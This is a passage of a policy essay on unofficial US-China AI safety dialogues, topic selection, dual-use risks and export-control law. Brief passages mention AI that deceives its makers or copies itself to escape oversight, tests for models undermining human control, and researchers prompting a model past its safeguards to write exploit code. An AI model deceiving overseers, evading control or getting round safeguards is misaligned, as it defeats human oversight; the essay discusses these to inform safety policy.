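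The explanation fits, but four cases with the same donor are weak evidence for it. In the 1990s the United States also greatly feared that Russian warheads would be lost or stolen, and it had no comparable fear about China, so politics alone might explain the difference between the Russian and Chinese cases.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also uses the locks as a precedent and agrees that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. But it suggests that avoiding technical matters may be safer, because help with AI safety could also improve Chinese AI. It proposes that the two sides discuss incident reporting and risk management procedures instead. If Ding is right, people who discuss only procedures may not develop the trust they would need to share more sensitive information.

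### Working for a state and working for a company

The nuclear scientists worked for states, which is the biggest difference between their channels and any AI channel. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the 1988 experiment, each government owned its bombs, test site and secrets, and paid the people who took the measurements. Each could order its laboratories to take part, decide what they could reveal, and use the results in a treaty.

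Neither government has that kind of control over frontier AI companies, so OpenAI and Alibaba don't have to use a test just because both governments favor it. Private ownership does let a company adopt a better test quickly, without a treaty, but someone who can change what the company does has to hear about the test first. It therefore matters a great deal whether developers' engineers have attended the AI meetings or only professors and former officials.

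### Five meetings of AI scientists

The best-known channel is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), started it in 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. According to the series' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum runs the meetings and takes no money from AI companies.

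| Meeting | Company people among the signatories | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | None from a frontier developer | Worldwide coordination on safety research and regulation |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI) | No AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks |
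| Venice, September 2024 | Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Tang Jie (Zhipu) | Agreements on emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, research on checking safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI) | Required safety testing and monitoring, red lines that others can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, April 2026 | University scientists led the meeting | Tests before release for models with dangerous cyber abilities, delays where needed, shared warnings of attacks |

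IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories from the first four meetings, most of whom are academics. Some held senior positions at Chinese companies, including Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, and Li Hang, who signed as ByteDance's head of research. Among the leading American developers, only Anthropic had an employee on the lists, and no signatory gave OpenAI, Google or Meta as an employer.

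The scientists have had good access to officials, especially in China. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that after the Beijing meeting they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. The organisers reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In 2025 Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, met a group of experts that included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had attended that year's dialogue, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). Chen spoke about collaboration and a governance framework, but the city's account includes no commitments.

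The red lines have not held. In March 2024 the scientists wanted to prohibit the development of AI that enables cyberattacks. Two years later, the London statement reported that some frontier systems could carry out offensive cyber operations that had once taken specialists weeks. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that groups with very few resources could have some of the cyberattack abilities of a state within a year.

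The London statement is more practical than the earlier ones, perhaps because the danger had become easier to see. It calls on developers and governments to agree on thresholds of cyber ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, backed by a legal agreement because voluntary promises are not enough. For open-weight models, it recommends removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. An engineer could start work from these recommendations, but they include no test and do not specify where the thresholds should lie.

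The meetings may have influenced companies in ways that outsiders can't easily see. Two months after Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, Zhipu joined 15 other developers in making voluntary safety commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. The dialogue may have encouraged this, or Zhipu may already have been inclined to make such commitments. No developer has publicly credited IDAIS with a change to its tests or a delayed release.

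The case that IDAIS affected Chinese institutions is stronger. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese institutions that represents the country in AI safety exchanges. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of growing interest among Chinese scientists, some of whom took part in international forums and statements, including the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. IDAIS would have been only one influence among several. Still, foreign engineers now have a Chinese body to approach. One member of the network is the state-run China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, and two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement.

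### Company staff in Geneva

OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere took part in two private meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, which usually mediates in conflicts in the Middle East, convened the meetings, and the Financial Times revealed them the following January. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and state-backed institutions, while ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu stayed away. According to DailyAI, Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not attend. The American, British and Chinese governments also knew in advance.

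The companies sent scientists and policy experts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. They discussed the risks of AI, spending on safety research, and proposals before the UN Security Council and the British summit. Participants said their eventual aim was to have scientific methods for developing more advanced AI safely.

The participants published no joint document. The meetings were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether, for example, an American developer changed a test because of something a Tsinghua professor said. The two sides were also unevenly represented. A Chinese professor might pass a good idea on to ByteDance, but could not describe what its engineers had seen in training or promise that they would use the idea.

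### A glossary, and draft rules for military AI

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It has continued through the pandemic and two changes of American president. Two private foundations have funded it, and almost 40 experts have met over twelve rounds, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). Most of the participants Brookings and Tsinghua have publicised are scholars and former officials, including Xiao Qian on the Chinese side. Engineers from AI companies have not had a visible role.

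Its main product is a glossary of AI terms used in national security, with American and Chinese definitions side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It is a modest tool, but negotiators and translators could already use it. China Focus considers it more precise than anything the US government has produced, but points out that its definitions have no route to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes American technical standards. Neither government has publicly adopted the glossary.

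R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability in the outcomes". They can quietly use ideas that look promising and ignore the rest. This makes officials more comfortable with the talks but also makes the results nearly impossible to trace.

Ryan Hass of Brookings describes the official Geneva talks of May 2024 as "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations about the agenda. The Brookings dialogue had been running for more than four years by then, but whatever its participants had learned about each other's priorities was not enough to prepare the officials.

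Another group of Americans and Chinese met in Thailand that same month. According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, its members had close government ties, including retired general Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The article identifies no AI company among the participants and does not name the Chinese delegates. The group worked on military AI, so its methods are more relevant here than its subject.

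One exercise involved two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's AI-controlled weapon hits an aircraft and kills the other country's pilot, and the country that owns the weapon says the algorithm made a mistake. The participants soon saw that nobody would believe this unless that country could show how it had tested the weapon beforehand. A former American official in the group thinks the exercise persuaded the Chinese side that general principles would not be enough.

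The group had already spent several years on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Shanahan said that the two sides talked past each other until they wrote their definitions down. The group then drafted standards for testing military AI and investigating accidents. Under these standards, a country whose weapon had failed would have to find the cause and fix it before using the weapon again. During a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level", which appalled the Americans. He may have been joking, but the exchange shows why two sides that both favour "safe" weapons still have to agree on an acceptable error rate.

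The Americans hoped to finish the testing standards in Thailand. They had met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to brief them afterwards, so the draft had a better chance of reaching government than most such papers. Neither military has announced that it uses the standards, but both keep their test procedures secret, and those procedures may include some of the text.

One participant in the unofficial dialogues claimed that without them, AI would probably not have made the agenda of the 2023 Biden-Xi summit, because officials first had to get comfortable with the subject. This is plausible, since diplomats rarely propose topics they do not understand. But participants have a reason to believe their dialogues mattered, and this one spoke anonymously.

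### Fudan, and a dozen dialogues

On 10 March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI and to discuss international coordination. China Focus mentions no company engineers or joint product. Fynn Heide, who heads the Forum, also led a delegation that month to Tsinghua's College of AI, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Meetings like these help people keep in touch between the larger dialogues. These took place only months ago, so it would be unfair to expect a working tool from them already.

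Kimmel reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts twelve unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Each dialogue is probably a series of talks rather than a single meeting, since IDAIS alone has met five times. The total includes Chinese talks with other Western countries, so fewer than twelve are between the United States and China.

Some of the same people have taken part in several of these channels. Xiao and the analyst Paul Triolo, for example, were both delegates to a separate dialogue on the digital economy, which held its eighth round in Beijing in October 2025. The delegation lists in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) include investors, an insurance executive and a semiconductor association, but no leading AI developer. The delegates recommended a high-level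 dialogue on loss of control that would include "leading labs", and they wanted AI companies involved in future talks so that governments would not be talking only to each other.

Companies seem more willing to join a process that includes many countries. Huawei staff and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, contributed to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They helped decide which research should come first, which is much easier than sharing test results with a competitor.

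People who attend unofficial dialogues may also overestimate what governments can do with them. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in AI safety or unofficial talks, to rate possible topics for an official dialogue. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The survey was very small and drew only on one diplomat's contacts, but the former officials had seen such talks fail.

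The safety reports that developers publish are a rough measure of how far the discussions have reached. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites Concordia figures showing that only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any model they released over the past year. The other five may have run tests without publishing the results. A conversation in Beijing or Venice may have influenced some of the five that did publish, but none of the dialogues has produced evidence of this.

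## Choosing subjects that can be discussed safely

According to the Carnegie Endowment, the 2024 Geneva talks achieved little partly because the two delegations had come to discuss different things. Engineers can avoid this by agreeing on subjects in advance. But choosing subjects is harder for them than for diplomats, because some of what engineers know about making AI safe would also help the other country make it more powerful.

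Researchers have tried several ways of choosing subjects, from comparing official documents to polling former negotiators. The results are mostly similar for routine subjects such as reporting procedures. They differ most on biological weapons. Some experts put this subject at the top of the agenda because of the danger, while others would approach it very cautiously for the same reason.

### Proliferation and disclosure

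*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two risks of talks between rivals. "Proliferation" is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities, such as coding, can serve both good and harmful ends. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is the spread of information about how capable a country's or developer's systems already are, when the government wanted to keep that secret.

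An engineer who explains an unpublished training method contributes to proliferation. If she accidentally reveals that her company's unreleased model can break into bank networks, she has disclosed a capability, although nobody could build anything from the remark. The definition of capability disclosure depends on what the government wanted, so it also covers an engineer who deliberately tells a foreign colleague about such a capability in order to build trust.

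Disclosure is the harder of the two to prevent, because listeners can draw conclusions from harmless remarks. If a company mentions that it has started red teaming for a particular danger, the other side may infer that the company's models are getting close to posing that danger. A delegation that keeps returning to cyberattacks may reveal that it has seen something new. Guest and Williams worry that a rival could use such hints to choose weapons that get around a known defence, or to attack systems it has learned are fragile.

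They were less sure in 2024 whether disclosure would also speed up the race between developers, because the formal models they consulted had produced different results. A newer model in Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) gives some reason to think it could. In this model, a laboratory finds a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn the public. The warning proves only that the danger is real, but because advanced laboratories make such findings more often, a competitor will also treat it as a hint that it is falling behind.

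In the model, the competitor speeds up if it puts the chance that the sender is advanced above a threshold, *u*. Laboratories with a valuable lead lose most from being chased, so they keep quiet more often, and the competitor allows for that. When rewards for reporting are moderate, the chance that a warning makes the competitor speed up is *b*/*b*†. Here *b* is what the laboratory gains by reporting, and

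*b*† = *K*ₕ + (1 − *q*) *u* (*K*ₕ − *K*ₗ) / (*q* − *u*),

where *q* is the share of dangerous findings that come from advanced laboratories, and *K*ₕ and *K*ₗ are the losses that an advanced and a less advanced laboratory suffer when a competitor chases them. The formula applies when *q* is larger than *u*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 60 percent, *u* is 50 percent, *K*ₕ is 2 and *K*ₗ is 1, so *b*† is 4. If a government subsidy raises *b* from 2 to 3, laboratories issue 50 percent more warnings, as the government intended. But the chance that each warning sets off a chase also rises, from 50 to 75 percent. The competitor still thinks any given sender has a 50 percent chance of being advanced, so an official who studied only the warnings would see nothing wrong.

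Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can reduce the chasing by competitors that follows each public warning. This may help less between the United States and China, where the competitor could be using that channel.

The evidence from real companies is thin. When Anthropic announced in April that its unreleased Mythos Preview had found serious security flaws in widely used software, OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding accepts that public records cannot show whether OpenAI changed its release plans as a result. But OpenAI has reported that it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, which suggests that a rumour can be enough to prompt a company to act.

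### What both countries already say in public

The least risky way to find a subject is to read what each side has already published. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) compared more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries, in their original languages, to find agreement about AI's risks and how to govern it. It found strong or moderate overlap in concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and in support for involving many kinds of organisations in governance and for using AI to improve safety.

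This method takes little effort, and nobody has to reveal anything. It also gives negotiators an agenda that neither side can easily call foreign. But the two sides can use the same words and mean different things. In July, Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel points out that such words may refer to protecting users or to protecting a country's own technology from foreigners.

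Officials' public remarks have the same weakness. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said before the May summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In September, the United States made more specific proposals. It wanted to discuss monitoring of AI-directed cyberattacks, and raised the idea of asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Even so, both governments could agree that laboratories should share information without knowing which information would be safe to share.

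### Screening subjects for what they give away

Guest and Williams start by considering what information could leak. Their rule is roughly that participants should avoid unpublished technical details and unpublished information about what anyone's systems can do. Participants can still compare experience of regulating AI, debate how a catastrophe might happen, or discuss which international institutions to create. They can also work on keeping dangerous AI out of third countries, for example through norms about what researchers publish. They should not explain how companies protect their model weights, since a listener could use the explanation to get around those protections.

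A few kinds of technical research can also be discussed safely. One is anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model behaves strangely or receives an input unlike anything in its training. Another is research on how AI systems interact, which matters because systems from different companies can together cause an accident that none would cause alone. Neither does much to make a single model more capable.

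Guest and Williams admit that the rule limits what engineers can learn. Discussing published papers is safe, but engineers would learn more from hearing what went wrong in a model that nobody outside the company has seen.

RAND draws a simpler line between technical and nontechnical subjects. It counts risk-management frameworks, red lines, and the practical lessons of running a government testing institute as nontechnical. Americans might even learn more than they shared, because in January 2025, when RAND was writing, China's AI regulations already required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing it.

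RAND's line between technical and nontechnical subjects is easy to follow, but it protects better against proliferation than against disclosure. A competitor might find "We began testing for this in March" more interesting than an hour-long discussion of statistics, even though the statement isn't technical. Nontechnical talks therefore still need agreed limits.

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues rated four areas of safety research: verification (checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it), protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (shared computers and testing software) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves). For each area, they asked how far cooperation would create four risks.

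| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

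These are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The researchers conclude that verification and protocols suit rivals best, but they do not rule out the other two areas and rate no risk above moderate.

Protocols are relatively safe to discuss because they mostly record what both sides already know. A common definition of an AI incident is one example, and it would be useful because the two governments have announced an incident channel without one. Verification is a little riskier because an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees its security systems, and a partner could hide a back door in jointly written verification software. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

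Evaluations are difficult to discuss safely because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and their techniques may also help people who build models. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later put the phrase into the standing instructions of some products. A good test also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous capability a score to aim at.

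Guest and Williams consider some evaluations safer to discuss than others. They distinguish offensive capabilities, such as knowledge of how to make a biological weapon, from capabilities that would let a model evade human oversight, such as copying itself onto an outside server. A country could use offensive capabilities against its rival, but it is hard to see how it would use a model it could not control. Engineers could therefore share more about tests for evasion.

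They caution that a test of whether a model can act independently is also useful for designing AI agents. This matters more today than it did in 2024, because agents have since become a major business. But the need for these tests has grown too. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on research priorities describes models that undermine human control as a major challenge "to safety testing in practice".

Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves safety against how much it improves capability, rather than sorting subjects into safe and unsafe. He imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks Americans should want even their adversaries to adopt it. If a technical discussion seems too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

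The principle is sensible, but nobody can measure "25 percent safer" well enough to apply it mechanically. Small gains in capability would also add up. Ten such techniques would make a model about 22 percent more capable if their effects multiplied, so somebody would have to keep a running total. Sheehan says the two sides should monitor the balance closely. The engineers who would share the techniques are probably best able to do this.

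### Thirteen opinions about twelve topics

Talks on a subject that is safe to discuss may still produce no results. Kimmel used a 2026 survey to assess which topics might produce results in talks between the governments. The respondents were seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump and Biden, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety work. They rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 on feasibility, the chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and on value, the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Kimmel took some of the topics from Siddiqui and colleagues and others from news coverage of the planned dialogue.

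Four topics led when he combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that current or near-future models will help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk, which the two governments had already discussed under Biden

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable, but the unofficial group saw the topics as more urgent and thought nearly all of them more feasible. Among the former officials, only two topics scored above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and close security holes in open-source software. The software topic did not make the combined top four. The three topics that joined nuclear risk there ranked highly because of their scores for value or the unofficial group's optimism. The former officials doubted that governments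 would make much progress on any of those three.

Thirteen people are too few to settle much. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the officials' average would have risen by almost 0.3 on a 1-to-5 scale, which could reorder topics with similar scores. All thirteen were Kimmel's contacts or came through referrals, and a different diplomat might have found more pessimistic officials or more cautious scientists. The officials had also all served the same government, so their scores are at best an informed guess about what Beijing would accept.

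The survey is still a useful warning about who should choose the subjects, because scientists who have never seen a dialogue collapse over Taiwan may pick topics that can be discussed only when relations are good. Kimmel also plausibly argues that the weapons and non-state topics scored highly because people can discuss these threats technically and the two governments' interests generally align. For example, neither government wants terrorists to have a capable AI assistant.

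Americans have a particular reason to raise biological weapons with Chinese developers. A recent evaluation found that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests for help with such weapons less reliably than American models did, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Yet an organiser concerned about leaks would try hardest to avoid a detailed discussion of how to test for this danger.

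### One test at three levels of detail

Part of the conflict goes away once the participants specify how much detail they mean. Suppose that a company wants to tell engineers from the other country how it tests whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. It could describe the test in three ways:

1. That it does the test. Before every major release, the company checks whether the model would give real help, and holds the release back if it would.
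2. How it organises the test. The company recruits volunteers with some scientific training and divides them at random. Half may use the model and half only an ordinary internet search. Both groups attempt harmless tasks that need similar skills, and the graders do not know who had the model. The company has decided beforehand how large a difference between the groups would delay the release, and who can order the delay.
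3. What the questions are. The company hands over the tasks, the marking key, and the prompts or extra training that drew the best performance from the model.

The questions are dangerous even if no single one gives a recipe. A full set shows which steps specialists consider difficult, and the marking key helps with them. Applied to this test, the methods for choosing subjects would give roughly these answers:

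| Method | That the company tests | How it organises the test | The questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare published documents | Yes, if both countries mention the danger | No guidance | No guidance |
| Screen for proliferation and disclosure | Yes, if already public | Yes, in general terms | No |
| Rate areas of research | Yes | Yes, as a written protocol | Mostly no |
| Keep to nontechnical subjects | Yes | Only the thresholds and who decides | No |
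| Weigh safety against capability | Yes | Yes | Only if safety gains far more |
| Poll experienced people | Yes, as a first step | Later, if talks go well | No guidance |

The useful subject to discuss is how to organise the test. With a description of the method, a Chinese laboratory could build its own version with its own biologists, which would also meet Cai Cuihong's condition that each country keep sensitive biological data at home. The visitors could find mistakes without seeing the test questions. They might notice that the groups were too small to show a difference, or that the company had tested a version of the model that still refused dangerous requests, so the result was weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get.

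*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) uses a similar grading for outside testers, classing the information that developers could give them as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. A list of the model's safeguards counts as minimal, while collections of hostile prompts come only with comprehensive access. A developer that would limit what it gives its own evaluators should be at least as careful with a rival's evaluators.

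Leaving out detail works better against proliferation than against disclosure. A company that had never tested for biological risks and suddenly announced that it did would reveal something to its competitors. So would a company that said it had switched from written questions to practical trials because its models had started answering every written question correctly. One solution is for all the companies to run the same kind of test on every major model, on a fixed schedule. The fact that a company was testing would then reveal nothing new, though the results still might. Export-control law can also forbid a conversation that all of these methods would allow.

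### If safety makes the rival's models better

The strongest objection is that choosing subjects carefully cannot solve the problem, because knowledge that makes models safer is often useful for other purposes. RAND gives three examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that rate well. This can make a model refuse to help a criminal, or make it follow Communist Party doctrine. A test of whether a model can conduct cyberattacks can also help train it to conduct them. Research into how models work internally, which many people do for safety, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are.

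RAND also worries that a successful safety technique could encourage riskier use. If Chinese models became more reliable, China's army might put them into weapons it would not otherwise trust them with, even though the models could still fail. American officials similarly feared that if Pakistan had locks for its nuclear weapons, it might feel surer of controlling them and keep them at higher readiness.

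This complicates the method of looking for agreement in documents. Siddiqui and colleagues found that reliability is among the subjects on which the two countries agree, but it is also the quality that military commanders would most want in their AI systems.

One reply is that skilled Chinese researchers will discover most of these techniques anyway. RAND agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. This is a good point about unpublished methods, because if the best Chinese models are about seven months behind, three months is a large part of the American lead. But there is no lead left to protect once a method has been published. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and Chinese developers have had it for years. Much safety research is public in this way, and American and Chinese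 researchers already do some of it together. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, and Bucknall and colleagues found that it had kept that position since.

A better reply is that some safety techniques remove dangerous abilities. Developers can filter weapons-related material out of the data before they train a model, or try to remove such knowledge from an open-weight model so thoroughly that it is hard to train back in. These techniques would not make a military more willing to trust the model with weapons. Americans would be safer if Chinese developers used them, because anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model. Sharing these techniques would pass Sheehan's test even on pessimistic guesses about the numbers.

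Company researchers seem to accept at least part of this reasoning. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which includes both techniques and the screening of commercial DNA orders. Except for sensitive intellectual property, it describes sharing much of what is learned from such research as a mutual interest with "little to no competitive cost".

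The reply does not cover every case. Suppose an American company discovered a reliable way to stop very capable models from deceiving their operators. Chinese developers who learned it could safely give their models far more work, which might benefit them greatly. It would also remove one of the main ways a Chinese laboratory could lose control of a system and harm people everywhere. The company would probably share the method if it followed Sheehan's reasoning, but would at least wait if it followed RAND's. Nobody has found such a method yet, so the two governments still have time to decide what they would do with one.

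## What the law lets companies share

An engineer can break the law even by discussing a subject that reveals nothing dangerous. Suppose she works for an American developer that uses two groups of volunteers to test for biological risk, and she wants to discuss the tests with an engineer at a Chinese company. American export controls, American antitrust law and several Chinese laws could all apply to the conversation. Legislators wrote most of these rules with machine tools, price-fixing and government files in mind, so the rules often fit such conversations poorly.

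### When a conversation is an export

American controls on civilian exports apply to information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces them through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and development includes testing prototypes. People can export technology by email, by showing a screen or by talking. A step-by-step account of how a company got the best performance out of an unreleased model may well count as technology, but the sentence "we test every major model for biological risk" does not, since nobody could build anything from it.

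The engineer can also make an export by sharing technology with a colleague in her own office. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. This does not apply to green-card holders or to protected persons such as refugees, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. Sharing with a Chinese colleague who has a green card therefore raises no export question, but sharing with a Chinese colleague on a work visa raises the same question as sharing with an engineer in Beijing.

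Often no licence is necessary. The Commerce Control List sets out which items need a licence for which countries. Anything else under the EAR is labelled EAR99 and can usually go to China without a licence, unless the recipient or the intended use is a problem. The list has no entry in force for general-purpose AI models, so most of what the engineer would say about organising a test is probably EAR99. Her test questions are riskier because the list includes some technology for producing dangerous pathogens and developing hacking tools, which is close to what a dangerous-capability evaluation asks about. A deliberate violation can mean up to twenty years in prison, so engineers should not classify the material themselves.

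### What publication changes

Publication removes most of these problems. Under the rule in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the EAR once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website or presenting it at a conference open to the interested public is enough. The exclusion also covers manuscripts, so the engineer can send a draft to a Chinese co-author or a foreign reviewer if she intends to make it public once a journal accepts it. She cannot rely on the exclusion for a closed workshop where participants promise to keep the discussion private, which is how most of the unofficial dialogues work.

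A related exclusion covers fundamental research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts what researchers discover and intend to publish, but not controlled technology they are given to do the work. Researchers in a joint American-Chinese study could therefore share their findings freely but might need a licence for a tool that one side supplied.

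There is also an exclusion for technical standards, and its history is a useful warning. Huawei went onto the Entity List, the main American trade blacklist, in May 2019. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, American companies then stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed Chinese firms were taking part, and the bodies began to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation told the bureau that it was missing urgent information about cyber incidents. The bureau loosened the rules in 2020, 2022 and 2024, and concluded that losing American influence over standards was much more dangerous than releasing some low-level technology.

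The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* explains that since July 2024 such a release has been outside the EAR if it meets three conditions. The release must be for work on a standard, the technology must be EAR99 or in one of a few permitted categories, and the standard must be intended for publication. A standard can be any document that sets out rules or guidelines for repeated use, so a written protocol for a safety test may qualify. The Linux Foundation suggests keeping clear evidence of the intention to publish, such as meeting minutes.

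### Who is on the Entity List

The Chinese engineer's employer matters more than almost anything else. American companies generally need a licence to give a firm on the Entity List anything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 technology that could go to an unlisted Chinese firm without one. An engineer at an American company may discuss published papers with someone from a listed firm, but she would need a licence or an exclusion before explaining an unpublished method.

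Several likely partners are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. According to the Federal Register, the department added Zhipu and its subsidiaries in January 2025, accusing them of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing ten months earlier. The department later added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on similar grounds, citing its large AI models and computing chips. The academy belongs to CnAISDA, China's official AI safety network, so even a meeting with the network can raise a licensing question.

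DeepSeek is not on the list. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding it, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The panel made its decision in 2025, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). If the administration lists DeepSeek next month, the engineer could then need a licence to describe a method to the company that needs no licence today.

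In June 2026 the United States added Alibaba to a different list, that of "Chinese military companies", according to Frontado (2026), in *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions*. That designation mainly affects business with the Pentagon and does not by itself require an export licence, though cautious legal departments may treat the two lists the same way.

A company's ownership may soon matter too. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its end-user controls to companies at least half owned by firms already subject to them, then suspended the extension as relations improved. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, the day the trade truce expires. If the suspension lapses, the engineer will need to know who owns the company they are dealing with.

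### The order on Fable and Mythos

Until June 2026, most American companies assumed that letting a foreigner use a model over the internet was not an export. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few partners who defend software against attack. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either version. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

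The order applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government had found only a narrow way around the safeguards, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by frontier developers.

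The government had acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its tests were sound, the order denied Chinese users a capability that a Chinese company already offered.

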